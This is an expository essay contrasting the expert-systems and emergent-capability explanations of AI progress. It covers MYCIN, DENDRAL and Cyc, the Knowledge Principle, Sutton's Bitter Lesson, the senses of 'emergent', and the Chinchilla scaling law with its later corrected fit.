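# Two views of AI progress, expert systems and emergent capabilities, and what each predicts

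## Expert systems, learned models and the two explanations of progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds programs for tasks that require knowledge or judgment when people do them, such as diagnosing a disease or translating a sentence. People can write the necessary knowledge into a program as rules, or they can build a program that extracts it from examples. Both approaches have produced working systems, and each comes with its own explanation of why AI improves. The first is that AI improves as people put more of what they know into machines, field by field. The second is that AI improves because general learning methods get more computing power and data, and abilities appear that nobody designed one by one. The two explanations lead to different expectations about what future systems will do and how much warning people will have.

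### One task, done two ways

When a patient has a bacterial infection of the blood, the doctor needs to know which microbe is responsible, because the choice of drug depends on it. An early laboratory test, the Gram stain, dyes some bacteria purple (Gram-positive) and others pink (Gram-negative), so a technician can sort them by colour and shape under a microscope.

In the 1970s a team at Stanford University built a program called MYCIN to advise on such cases. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that solves problems in one field by applying rules taken from human specialists. One of its rules is roughly that if the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. The 0.6 is a "certainty factor", a number between −1 and +1 that indicates how strongly the conditions support the conclusion.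 Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* reproduces another rule, which uses that conclusion to select treatment: if the organism is *Bacteroides*, choose from five drugs, with clindamycin and chloramphenicol rated highest.

The original MYCIN had 200 such rules, which formed its knowledge base, the store of facts and rules about the subject. A separate program, the inference engine, worked out which rules to apply and drew the conclusions. MYCIN's engine mostly ran backwards. It started from a goal (identify the organism), found the rules that could settle it, and asked the physician for the facts those rules needed. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter by the system's builders, defines an expert system partly as one that people can understand and easily add new knowledge to. Keeping the rules separate from the engine makes adding knowledge easier, because someone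 can teach MYCIN about another drug by adding a rule, without changing the engine.

Sroka-Oleksiak, Pardyl and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Driven Rapid Identification of Bacterial and Fungal Pathogens in Blood Smears*, instead trained a neural network to identify the species from a microscope image. They gathered 16,637 images of Gram-stained samples from sepsis patients in Kraków, and laboratory tests supplied the correct species for each. A neural network is a large set of simple arithmetic units arranged in layers, where each connection between units has an adjustable strength. Those strengths make up most of the network's parameters, the numbers that training changes. During training, the network produces an answer, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it. For the bacteria, the team repeated this process over the full set of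 training images 150 times.

MYCIN's rule needs a person to look down the microscope and type in "rod". The network works directly from the pixels, and nobody told it what a rod looks like. On images from patients not in its training data, it correctly identified bacteria about 77% of the time and yeast-like fungi about 71%. It had trouble telling apart closely related, nearly identical species such as *Staphylococcus hominis* and *Staphylococcus haemolyticus*.

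Experts also contributed to this system. Laboratory staff had established the right answers, and microbiologists outlined cells by hand in hundreds of sample images to teach an earlier stage of the system where one cell ends and the next begins. But they supplied their knowledge as examples, and it is hard to recover from the system in a form anyone can check. Shadbolt (2022), in *From So Simple a Beginning*, contrasts this with a rule that classes a white blood cell count under 2,500 as low. A doctor can read and dispute that rule, whereas in a deep network the equivalent decision is spread over huge tables of numbers. According to *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing*, most software that advises clinicians still consists of expert systems. The difficulty of checking learned models may be one reason hospitals have kept the older method.

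The current argument about progress is mostly about language models, a bigger kind of neural network that learns to predict the next word in a text (strictly, the next "token", which is a word or part of one). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns a broad base of information from billions or trillions of examples. Post-training then refines the model using selected examples, human ratings of its answers, or tasks such as mathematics and coding where a program can check the result. The Kraków network also used pretraining, on a small scale, since the part that processes bacterial images had first learned from ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).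 Pretraining alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months for a leading model.

Expert systems and learned models both date from the early years of AI. The field got its name at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and Frank Rosenblatt developed an early neural network, the perceptron, in 1958. Expert systems grew out of work at Stanford from the mid-1960s, starting with a chemistry program called DENDRAL, and boomed commercially in the 1980s. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, dates the peak of AI conference attendance to 1986 and the low point to around 1999. Methods that learn from data had entered the mainstream of language processing by about 1992, and neural networks went from marginal to central in AI in the 2010s.

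### Two views, four claims

In the expert-systems view, AI progress consists mainly of building explicit human knowledge into machines, one domain at a time. In the emergent-capability view, abilities arise from general learning as computation, data and model size grow, without anyone designing each ability. Each view combines four claims, and people who argue about the views are often arguing about different claims.

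| Question | Expert-systems view | Emergent-capability view |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the knowledge come from? | People write it in | The system learns it from data |
| When do people know what the system can do? | Beforehand, because they specified it | Afterwards, when they test it |
| How wide is an advance? | One domain at a time | Many domains at once |
| What is the pace? | Steady, as knowledge accumulates | Possibly in jumps, as models pass thresholds |

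One can accept parts of each column. The Kraków network, for example, fits partly in each. Its knowledge came from training, which puts it in the right column on the first row. But its developers chose the list of species before training began, and it only identifies microbes, so it belongs in the left column on the second and third rows. A lot of applied machine learning is mixed in this way.

Shadbolt credits learned networks with matching or beating human experts at a range of tasks, but he argued in 2022 that AI systems remained narrow, each good at its own task and poor at carrying skill over to another. Later systems are evidence against his claim about narrowness. Bengio and colleagues devote their whole report to "general-purpose" AI, in which one model writes code, summarises documents and answers science questions. They also describe its abilities as "jagged", because it fails at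 some easy tasks while succeeding at hard ones, so a model that works in many domains may not be equally good in all of them.

The distinction in the first row is less clear than it looks. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, a critique of common claims about language models, point out that when a model performs badly in some area, developers collect, label or write more data for that area. Rogers and Luccioni regard this as another way of putting in hand-curated knowledge. Someone who agrees can accept that every parameter is learned and still think that human expertise determines how fast models improve in each domain. The obvious reply is that an example provides much less knowledge than a rule. The label "*E. coli*" gives the answer for one image, but the network still has to learn which visual features matter. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether supplying examples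 counts as supplying knowledge, and the answer may well differ between a species label and a specialist's worked solution to a hard problem.

The claim about pace is the least closely tied to either view. Hand-written programs can also improve suddenly. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) notes that a program that works only when complete will show a sudden gain when its last piece is added. Learned systems can also improve very smoothly. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute, describe gradual curves. So a jump, or the lack of one, doesn't settle where a system's knowledge came from.

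A combined view holds that capable systems need both learning and structure or knowledge that people build in. One person might hold this view because learning alone seems unreliable, and another because relying on written rules alone seems like too much work, and they would build rather different machines.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

The word "emergent" causes more trouble than any other in this debate, because writers use it for at least three properties.

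An ability is sometimes called emergent when developers did not explicitly train for it. A common example is the ability of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, to take on a new task after a few examples in its prompt. Rogers and Luccioni point out that this could mean either that the training data held nothing relevant to the ability or only that the developers didn't know what the data held. ChatGPT's plausible-looking (and often illegal) chess moves surprised people, but the web is full of chess transcripts. Rogers and Luccioni say they know of no evidence for emergence in the first, stronger sense, since nobody has a good method for tracing an output back to everything in the training text that might have contributed to it. This is a fair objection, but the lack of such a method also makes it hard to show that a given ability is only a reworking of something in the data.

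The second meaning is an ability that is absent in small models and present in large ones. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the problems right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

The third is an ability that nobody could have predicted from smaller models. People infer this one from the second. Krakauer and colleagues quote the definition that popularised the term, from a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and co-authors. Under that definition, emergent abilities are absent from small models but present in large ones, and "thus" cannot be predicted by extrapolating from small models. That inference needs an argument, because an ability could be missing from every small model and still be predictable if some other measurement improves smoothly and indicates when the ability will arrive.

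Either kind of emergence can occur without the other. Researchers trained a network only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and found what looked like an internal representation of the board, which it had not been trained to build. This is emergence in the first sense, with no change of scale. Krakauer and colleagues caution that the representation may be closer to a bag of separate tricks than to a compact model of the board. Emergence in the second sense could occur alone if developers trained models of every size on addition and only the largest learned it.

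Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, record a still looser usage that covers every capability a model develops implicitly during pretraining. By that standard almost everything a language model does is emergent, and the word means little more than "learned". Philosophers and physicists use an older meaning, which concerns the relation between a whole and its parts and requires no sudden jump. For example, the flow of a fluid can be described without tracking each molecule. Kim (2024), in *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, places neural networks under the "weak" version of this idea, in which the interactions of the parts fully explain what the whole does. From here on, "emergent ability" means an ability absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, unless otherwise noted.

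### Symbolic and connectionist AI

The two views correspond poorly to the older dispute between symbolic and connectionist AI. Symbolic systems hold knowledge as statements and rules that a person can read, while connectionist systems hold it in the connection strengths of a neural network. These approaches differ in the form of the knowledge, but the first row of the table concerns its source. People confuse the two distinctions because the best-known examples differ in both. MYCIN was symbolic and hand-written, while today's language models are connectionist and learned.

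Programs can also learn symbolic rules. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) describes an expert system with two sets of rules for the same 17 diseases. Plant pathologists dictated one set, and a learning program derived the other from a few hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed. On 340 cases, the system's first choice was right 71.8% of the time with the experts' rules and 97.6% with the learned ones. The gap would be weaker evidence for the learned rules if the program had learned from some of the same 340 cases. The learned rules were still ordinary if-then statements that a person could read. Shavlik, Mooney and Towell note that symbolic and neural learning programs usually take the same input, examples labeled with the correct class.

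Some learned systems use neither hand-written rules nor neural networks. IBM's speech recognition group, working from the 1970s, used tables of word-to-word probabilities calculated from large amounts of text. In *Cultryx*, Marshall, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on emergency-department records to predict which patients have bacteria in the blood. The model consists of decision trees, which are branching series of questions about temperature, blood counts and the like. An algorithm chose the questions and cut-offs from the data. The team then simplified the model into a points score that a doctor can add up at the bedside. With both versions set to catch 95% of true infections, the full model would have let doctors skip a blood culture in 26% of visits, and the score in 21%. The score's points came from the data, although it looks like something a committee of specialists might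 have written. For many of its cut-offs, such as a temperature above 38°C, the team used clinicians' existing thresholds.

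## The case that progress comes from knowledge supplied by experts

*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) is the fullest statement of the expert-systems view. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued that a program's power comes mostly from the knowledge it contains, and much less from the quality of its reasoning methods. Both had spent years building knowledge into programs. Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, had helped create DENDRAL, the chemistry program from which expert systems grew. Lenat had written programs designed to make mathematical discoveries, and by the mid-1980s he was leading the Cyc project at MCC, a research company in Austin, Texas.

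### The Knowledge Principle

Lenat and Feigenbaum define intelligence as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in what looks like an immense search space (the set of all candidate answers). A program can search such a space faster, or it can know enough to ignore most of it. Their Knowledge Principle is that a system performs at a high level "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". This knowledge includes facts, concepts, and heuristics (rules of thumb that usually help but can fail). It has to be specific because, in their view, very little of what an expert knows would still be useful if restated to apply across fields.

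John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", read a draft of the paper in 1987. He replied that researchers had always accepted the need for domain knowledge, so the paper must be meant to claim something stronger. The published version does make a stronger claim, the "Knowledge is All There Is Hypothesis", which holds that intelligent behaviour requires no sophisticated reasoning method that is still undiscovered. According to the paper, researchers already understood deduction, induction and analogy well enough, and a strategy for choosing among them is itself knowledge that somebody can write down.

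Lenat and Feigenbaum also proposed a curve, marked by three thresholds, for how a program's performance on a task grows with its knowledge. The first threshold, well-formedness, is the minimum knowledge needed to state the problem. Between there and the second, competence, each added piece of knowledge improves performance more than the last. A program at the competence threshold does as well as a typical practitioner. The curve then flattens because new knowledge mostly concerns rare cases. At the third, the total expert threshold, the program handles nearly all of those cases too. Human experts fall between the second and third thresholds.

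By one estimate, many useful tasks are so narrow that 50 to 1,000 if-then rules are enough for competence, and about as many again take a program much of the way to total expertise. That estimate made the approach practical. Experts can't dictate the rules, because they have never spelled most of them out. Builders instead write a rough version, run it on cases, and turn the expert's corrections into new rules. Feigenbaum coined the name "knowledge engineering" for this work, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*. AI researchers call its slowness and cost the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

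Lenat and Feigenbaum cited as evidence thousands of expert systems from the previous decade, in fields from geology to financial services. These systems had little in common except weak reasoning and a large stock of heuristics. The sample is probably biased, since people tend to build expert systems for tasks that look narrow enough to write down.

### DENDRAL and the search for a molecule

Advocates of this view used DENDRAL as their main example. Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg built it with Bruce Buchanan and the chemist Carl Djerassi to work out the structure of molecules. A chemist often knows a compound's formula without knowing how its atoms connect. For example, the 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogens and one nitrogen in C20H43N can be joined in a great many ways. Chemists narrow these down using two kinds of measurement, both of which take expertise to interpret. A mass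 spectrometer breaks the molecules apart and weighs the fragments, and nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) gives information about the surroundings of individual atoms.

The table gives the number of structures that DENDRAL generated for this formula as its builders added each source of knowledge.

| Knowledge added | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Topology (limits of three-dimensional space) | 42,867,912 |
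| Valences (how many bonds each kind of atom forms) | 14,715,814 |
| Heuristics for reading the mass spectrum | 1,284,792 |
| Chemistry from first principles | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting NMR data | 1 |

Valences, mass-spectrum heuristics and chemical principles together cut the list by a factor of about 40, which left over a million candidates. The NMR rules removed all but one. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that by 1995 someone might use 43 million processors to speed up a blind search 43 million times, but that even in 1965 one could talk to the chemists who routinely solved such problems and encode what they knew.

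Lenat and Feigenbaum also argued more generally that in many problems the possibilities multiply with each step, so knowledge that narrows the search can help more than a faster computer. Suppose a game offers 30 moves at every turn. Looking ten moves ahead means examining 30^10 positions, or about 590 trillion, and a computer a million times faster gets only about four moves further in the same time. Knowledge that rules out all but three moves at each turn shrinks the ten-move search to 3^10, or 59,049 positions. They conceded that speed alone could be enough where the target stays fixed, such as beating every human at chess or understanding spoken words in real time.

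DENDRAL's numbers don't cleanly isolate the effect of knowledge, because the last step added NMR data about the molecule as well as rules for interpreting it. Chemistry also suited the method unusually well because, unlike most subjects, it provides an orderly list of possible answers. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, noted that DENDRAL's core was a search through all the isomers (structures that share a formula), and that the theory of chemical valence provided a clean space to search.

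### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

In *Major Lessons from This Work*, MYCIN's builders explain that they wanted to find out whether a program using only rules could perform at an expert level in a field as complex as medicine. Their knowledge base grew to about 500 rules as they extended the program from blood infections to meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord.

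MYCIN links its rules by backward chaining, which means working back from a goal. In one consultation that van Melle describes in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, the goal is to decide which organisms require treatment. One rule calls for treating an organism if the infection and the organism's identity are known and the organism is causing significant disease. The program has not yet established whether the disease is significant, so it makes that its new goal. Another rule gives strong evidence (0.9) of significant disease if the culture came from a normally sterile source and the organism is not a contaminant. The program must then determine whether the organism is a contaminant, which depends partly on whether laboratory staff added penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, to the culture. No rule supplies this fact, so the program asks the doctor.

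MYCIN drew its explanations from the same chain. A doctor who typed WHY at that point got the contaminant rule in English, with a list of the conditions already established. Typing WHY again displayed the rule about significant disease, one goal further up. Typing HOW displayed the rules behind an earlier conclusion. In another exchange, a user asked why the program had ruled out *Streptococcus*, and it replied with the rule that could have supported that identification and the condition that had failed, which was that the organism had to be a coccus (a round bacterium).

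MYCIN's explanations accurately described its reasoning because they came from the same rules that did the reasoning, but they did not explain why a rule was true. *Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that definitions, known causes and statistical correlations all had the same form in the knowledge base, so the program could not show a doctor which of these a rule expressed.

Several rules often supported the same answer, so MYCIN combined their certainty factors. For two positive factors X and Y, the formula was X + Y(1 − X). If one rule supports *E. coli* at 0.6 and another at 0.4, the result is 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76. The second rule closes 40% of the gap between 0.6 and 1, so the total never exceeds 1. The order of the rules makes no difference. MYCIN also gave a rule less weight when its conditions were uncertain. In Shortliffe's example, a rule of strength 0.8 has three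 conditions with certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. MYCIN multiplied the lowest certainty, 0.6, by the rule's strength to get 0.48.

These numbers are not probabilities, and MYCIN's builders admit in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that the scheme had weaknesses. A few weak rules agreeing with each other pushed the total towards 1 very quickly. Until the builders changed the formula, a single contrary rule could cancel eight or nine supporting ones. Experts also took into account how serious a mistake would be when they chose the number, so *Pseudomonas*, which often kills burn patients, got more weight than its frequency alone would justify. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later favoured belief networks, which do a similar job but are firmly based on probability theory.

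### MYCIN against physicians

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested whether MYCIN's prescriptions were good. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records, including tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. The team ran MYCIN on written summaries of the cases and gave the same summaries to five Stanford faculty specialists in infectious disease, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, each case had ten prescriptions.

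Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. They classed each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases where most raters accepted (of 10) | Cases where a treatable microbe went uncovered |
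|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN beat the best of them by only two ratings out of 80, on just ten cases, so the study is better evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists than that it surpassed them. The low scores for both MYCIN and the specialists also reflect how much experts disagreed. In one case, most raters agreed with MYCIN's choice of tuberculosis drugs, but two rated it unacceptable.

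Yu and colleagues credited the result largely to the knowledge base, which was more detailed on meningitis than most physicians' knowledge and more up to date than the textbooks. In one case, the recommended combination of drugs had appeared only in recent specialist journals. *Major Lessons from This Work* adds that simple backward chaining, a well-known method, was adequate for expert-level reasoning. The Knowledge Principle predicts both findings.

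The test covered a limited part of a doctor's job, though, because MYCIN started from notes written by people who had already examined the patients. Its builders planned to try it on hospital wards but never did, and they retired its infectious disease knowledge base in 1978.

### Brittleness and the Breadth Hypothesis

MYCIN chose from a fixed list of 120 organisms, and its builders recommended the design only for problems with a narrow scope and a bounded vocabulary. Outside those bounds, expert systems failed abruptly. Lenat and Feigenbaum treated this brittleness as the main limitation of the systems they were defending. They wrote that a program for diagnosing skin disease might decide that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles. MYCIN had similar gaps. McCarthy noted that it contained no knowledge of events occurring in time or of the fact that bacteria are organisms. Its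 builders could accept these gaps because the doctor using it had common sense.

People also run out of expertise, but they fail more gradually. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can fall back on general electronics, then on experience with other machines, such as switching them off and on or hitting them, and perhaps on what they remember from the last time their car broke down. The Breadth Hypothesis is that intelligent behaviour in unexpected situations often requires falling back on increasingly general knowledge or drawing an analogy with specific knowledge from a distant field. Lenat and Feigenbaum still expected most of a system's power to come from expertise in the task, so they did not see the hypothesis as a retreat from the Knowledge Principle.

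Connecting hundreds of expert systems would not provide this breadth, because each one relies on its own simplifications. A program that schedules factory machines may treat a milling machine as one solid object. If someone drills a hole through its base plate, a person can see that the machine still works for large parts but that small ones might fall through. The scheduler does not describe the machine in that much detail, and no other expert system is likely to have a description that fits.

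Understanding ordinary language also requires knowledge. In "the box is in the pen", the pen is an enclosure, and in "the ink is in the pen", it is something to write with. The grammar is the same in both, so readers have to rely on what they know about boxes, ink and pens. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that a writer can assume readers know between several hundred thousand and a few million such things about the world, which they called "consensus reality".

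### The plan for Cyc

Cyc was Lenat's attempt to give a machine the everyday knowledge that most people share. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) describes a plan to encode a one-volume desk encyclopedia by hand, along with the common sense that the encyclopedia's writers took for granted.

The team began with a short article on coke, the fuel made from coal. They put its stated facts into a frame, a record of one concept with labelled slots (colour: grey; ingredients: mostly carbon). They then looked for things a reader must already know: that half a lump of coke is still coke, that people class things as fuels by what they do and not how they look, and that nobody runs an industrial process unless its products are worth more than what goes in. The team was surprised by how often common sense involved economics and human motives.

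The team would treat about 400 articles this way, each of a different type. Then 10 to 50 lightly trained people would add the rest of the 30,000 articles by copying the most similar entry and editing it. The team estimated that this would take about 150 person-years at a paragraph a day. The estimate assumed that later articles would need fewer new common-sense frames. In autumn 1985 each new article still required dozens, but Lenat and colleagues guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would settle at one new frame for every ten articles. They wrote that if they couldn't represent an example of every type within a few years, it would be time to rethink the entire project.

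By 1987 the forecast was a knowledge base of under a million frames, which would take about a decade, two person-centuries of work and $50 million to build. Cyc overran that schedule by decades. The figure of a million came from three rough estimates. One multiplied the 30,000 articles by 30 frames each, and another, from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, assumed that a person forms four lasting memories an hour from birth to adulthood. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought 20% to 50% of the total might be enough.

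Hand-coding was meant to be only the first stage. Once the system knew enough, it would learn faster by reading, and after about another decade it would have human-level breadth and depth. It would then have to do its own research to go beyond what humanity knows.

Lenat's earlier work on machine learning explains why he put hand-coding first. His program AM started with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred heuristics, and it produced hundreds of surprising results before it stopped finding new ones. Its successor, Eurisko, ran for several thousand hours of computer time. Lenat had expected a shortage of computing time to limit both programs. He concluded instead that they had started with too little knowledge, because a system learns new things by relating them to knowledge it already has.

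Lenat and Feigenbaum saw overwhelming evidence for the Knowledge Principle and strong evidence for the Breadth Hypothesis, but only a moderate basis for the three stages and "suggestive" evidence that anyone could complete them before 2000. The profile *Doug Lenat* opens with his remark that anyone who gets a 2–10% chance of dramatically affecting how the world works should take it.

McCarthy also thought that expert systems needed common sense, and had written a paper on the subject. He was unsure whether people could add it piece by piece. He asked whether someone could teach MYCIN about time by adding rules, or would have to rewrite it with a new ontology, the basic set of kinds of things a system can represent. He guessed that MYCIN needed a new foundation but could keep its rules more or less intact. He also asked whether everything would need rewriting every five years.

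McCarthy's other main objection concerned combining what a system knows. Suppose it has a frame for horses and a frame for children's birthday parties, with nothing to connect them, and someone proposes bringing a horse to the party. The system would have to work out whether the horse is suitable for children of that age and what to do about the fearful ones. He thought this clearly required logic or something equivalent.

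The published paper mostly defers problems like these. When something proved awkward to represent, the Cyc team would add a new kind of slot. When the system was slow to find relevant knowledge, they would study how people avoid long searches and encode those methods too. This is a reasonable way to run an experiment, but it meant only a very large knowledge base could show whether knowledge is all there is.

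### Emergent intelligence without a bigger neural network

Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that crossing each of their thresholds would bring a "qualitative change in emergent intelligence", so they did not expect progress to stay slow and steady. They used "emergent" in their own sense, to mean that a program would become able to cope with unexpected situations and learn quickly as its knowledge grew, with that knowledge at first entered by hand. They also wanted programs to surprise their builders, arguing that a program that cannot do so teaches nobody anything about intelligence. Although they defended hand-coded knowledge, they were therefore close to the emergent-capability view on pace and predictability, and differed from it on where the knowledge would come from.

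They listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among vain hopes, along with the hope for a learning program that starts from scratch. They thought the evidence showed that almost all of a program's power comes from the amount of knowledge it has. They also doubted that highly parallel machines, including neural networks, would help much with hard problems. A million people working in parallel could not find a cure for cancer in a fifth of a second, because each experiment takes months and its results determine which ones to do next.

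The cancer example is a good argument about research that has to happen in sequence, but it has little bearing on whether a network could absorb a million facts that people have already written down. Lenat and Feigenbaum relied on a different claim to argue against that possibility, which was that a program must know a great deal before it can learn much from reading. If they were right, somebody had to hand-code that knowledge first. But if a program can work out what a pen is from how people use the word, the Knowledge Principle could be true even though hand-coding is unnecessary.

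## The case that abilities arise from learning and scale

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding success), thinks hand-coding knowledge is a mistake even as a first stage. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that researchers who write what they know into programs have repeatedly lost to researchers who used general methods and more computing power. The essay is the best-known argument for the emergent-capability view.

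### The bitter lesson

The argument starts from the price of a unit of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. A typical research project is too short to benefit much from this, so researchers work as if computing power were fixed. On that assumption, adding their own knowledge of the subject is one of the only ways to improve a program. Doing so does improve the program during the project, and Sutton adds that researchers find it satisfying.

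Later the gains from built-in knowledge level off. The knowledge makes programs more complicated and harder to adapt to methods that could use more computation, and people who have spent years on one approach are reluctant to leave it. Meanwhile computation has become far cheaper, and a program based on search or learning overtakes theirs. Search means examining many possible moves or answers, and learning means adjusting the program from data or experience, including games it plays against itself. Sutton's examples of this pattern are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

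The case depends mostly on the premise that search and learning keep improving as computation grows. Cheaper computation alone favours neither side, since expert systems also run faster on better machines. Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that a faster machine helps little where the possibilities multiply with each step. That is true of blind search, but a program that learns from experience which moves are worth examining acquires the knowledge they wanted experts to supply. Go programs, for example, learned through self-play to judge how good a position was.

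Sutton supports the premise with historical evidence and hedges it, writing that search and learning "seem to scale arbitrarily". His four examples are all fields where hand-written knowledge lost to these methods. In rough notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen replies that nobody uses deep learning to build a pocket calculator or an operating system. He also points out that in factoring large whole numbers, better algorithms from human understanding have contributed far more than faster hardware.

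Nielsen also complains that Sutton says general methods win "ultimately", which could mean in five years or a hundred, so a researcher with a three-year grant could accept the whole essay and still have good reason to write rules. Nielsen nonetheless guessed that computing power per unit cost might grow another millionfold over the next few decades, even as growth slowed.

Sutton goes further than his history and argues that the contents of minds, such as our ideas of space and objects, are too complex for anyone to write down. He recommends that people build in only the methods that can find and capture that complexity. He didn't mention language models and later criticized them, but his argument fits how companies came to build them.

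### Why predicting text could teach many things

A language model's only task in pretraining is to assign a probability to every possible next token. The penalty for each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. The average penalty over the text is the model's loss, which training reduces.

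A model can reduce its loss a good deal by learning which words are common, and further by learning grammar. The remaining errors occur where the next word depends on something else. Predicting the word after "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" requires some geography. Predicting what follows "48 plus 76 is" requires addition, or a memory of that particular sum. The next move in the record of a chess game depends on where the pieces are. Nobody has to set geography, addition or chess as a goal, because a model that lacks them predicts text less well.

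Learning a procedure can take up less room than memorising answers. For example, a procedure for adding is much smaller than a table of answers for the million ordered pairs of whole numbers below 1,000. The same reasoning applies to the everyday knowledge that Cyc's staff entered by hand. A model that can't distinguish a pen for writing from a pen for animals will be worse at predicting sentences about either.

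This argument shows only that an ability would be useful for prediction, and training may still fail to produce it. Training changes the parameters in small steps, and a shortcut that gives most of the benefit may be easier to reach. An ability that affects one token in a million reduces the average loss very little, however much people care about it. Some of what people know hardly appears in text. So the argument gives a reason to expect many abilities from one objective, but no way to tell which ones.

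### The scaling law

Scaling laws supply some of the evidence that Sutton's premise needs, because they measure how learning improves as people add computation. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Their team at the AI company DeepMind trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

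L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of training. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor, since nobody can always guess the next word of a text. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having a limited amount of training text. A and B set the sizes of these two terms, while the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink. Hoffmann and colleagues' constants were:

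L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

These turned out to be a poor fit. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered about 240 of the results from the coloured dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The original fitting program stopped before reaching the best values because it averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them. The published paper also rounded b to 0.28, which made the fit worse. The new estimates are still somewhat uncertain, especially B, which has a standard error of about 1,300.

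The correction resolved a contradiction. Hoffmann and colleagues had used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, but their own formula implied that about 70 tokens per parameter would be better. The corrected formula implies about 20, in line with the team's two other estimation methods.

The table applies the corrected formula to Chinchilla and to larger versions of it.

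| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.974 |
| 140 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0640 | 0.0752 | 1.956 |
| 70 billion | 2.8 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0583 | 1.957 |
| 140 billion | 2.8 trillion | 0.0640 | 0.0583 | 1.940 |

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so doubling both model size (N) and training data (D) quadruples it, from about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP to 2.4 × 10^24. The total loss falls by only 1.7%, because most of it is E, which no model can remove. The part above E falls by 22%. The typical probability given to the correct next token (the geometric mean) rises from 13.9% to 14.4%, and the formula's ceiling is about 16.2%. The model keeps improving with scale, but each further step takes much more compute than the last.

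Size and data also have to grow together. With 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.892, because the data term would not shrink. To find the best way to split a compute budget C, one can replace D with C/(6N) and solve for the N that minimizes the loss. The best N is proportional to C^(b/(a+b)), which is C^0.51 with the corrected constants, and the best D is then proportional to C^0.49. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the ratio of tokens to parameters stays nearly constant because a and b are nearly equal.

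The ratio of 20 is a rough guide. Besiroglu and colleagues found that ratios from 4 to 40 were consistent with their fit for budgets of 10^26 FLOP or more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget, and that developers give small models more text than this because small models are cheaper to run. The formula also has no term for overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) adds such a term, and its formula reduces to Hoffmann and colleagues' when data is plentiful and the model sees each example once.

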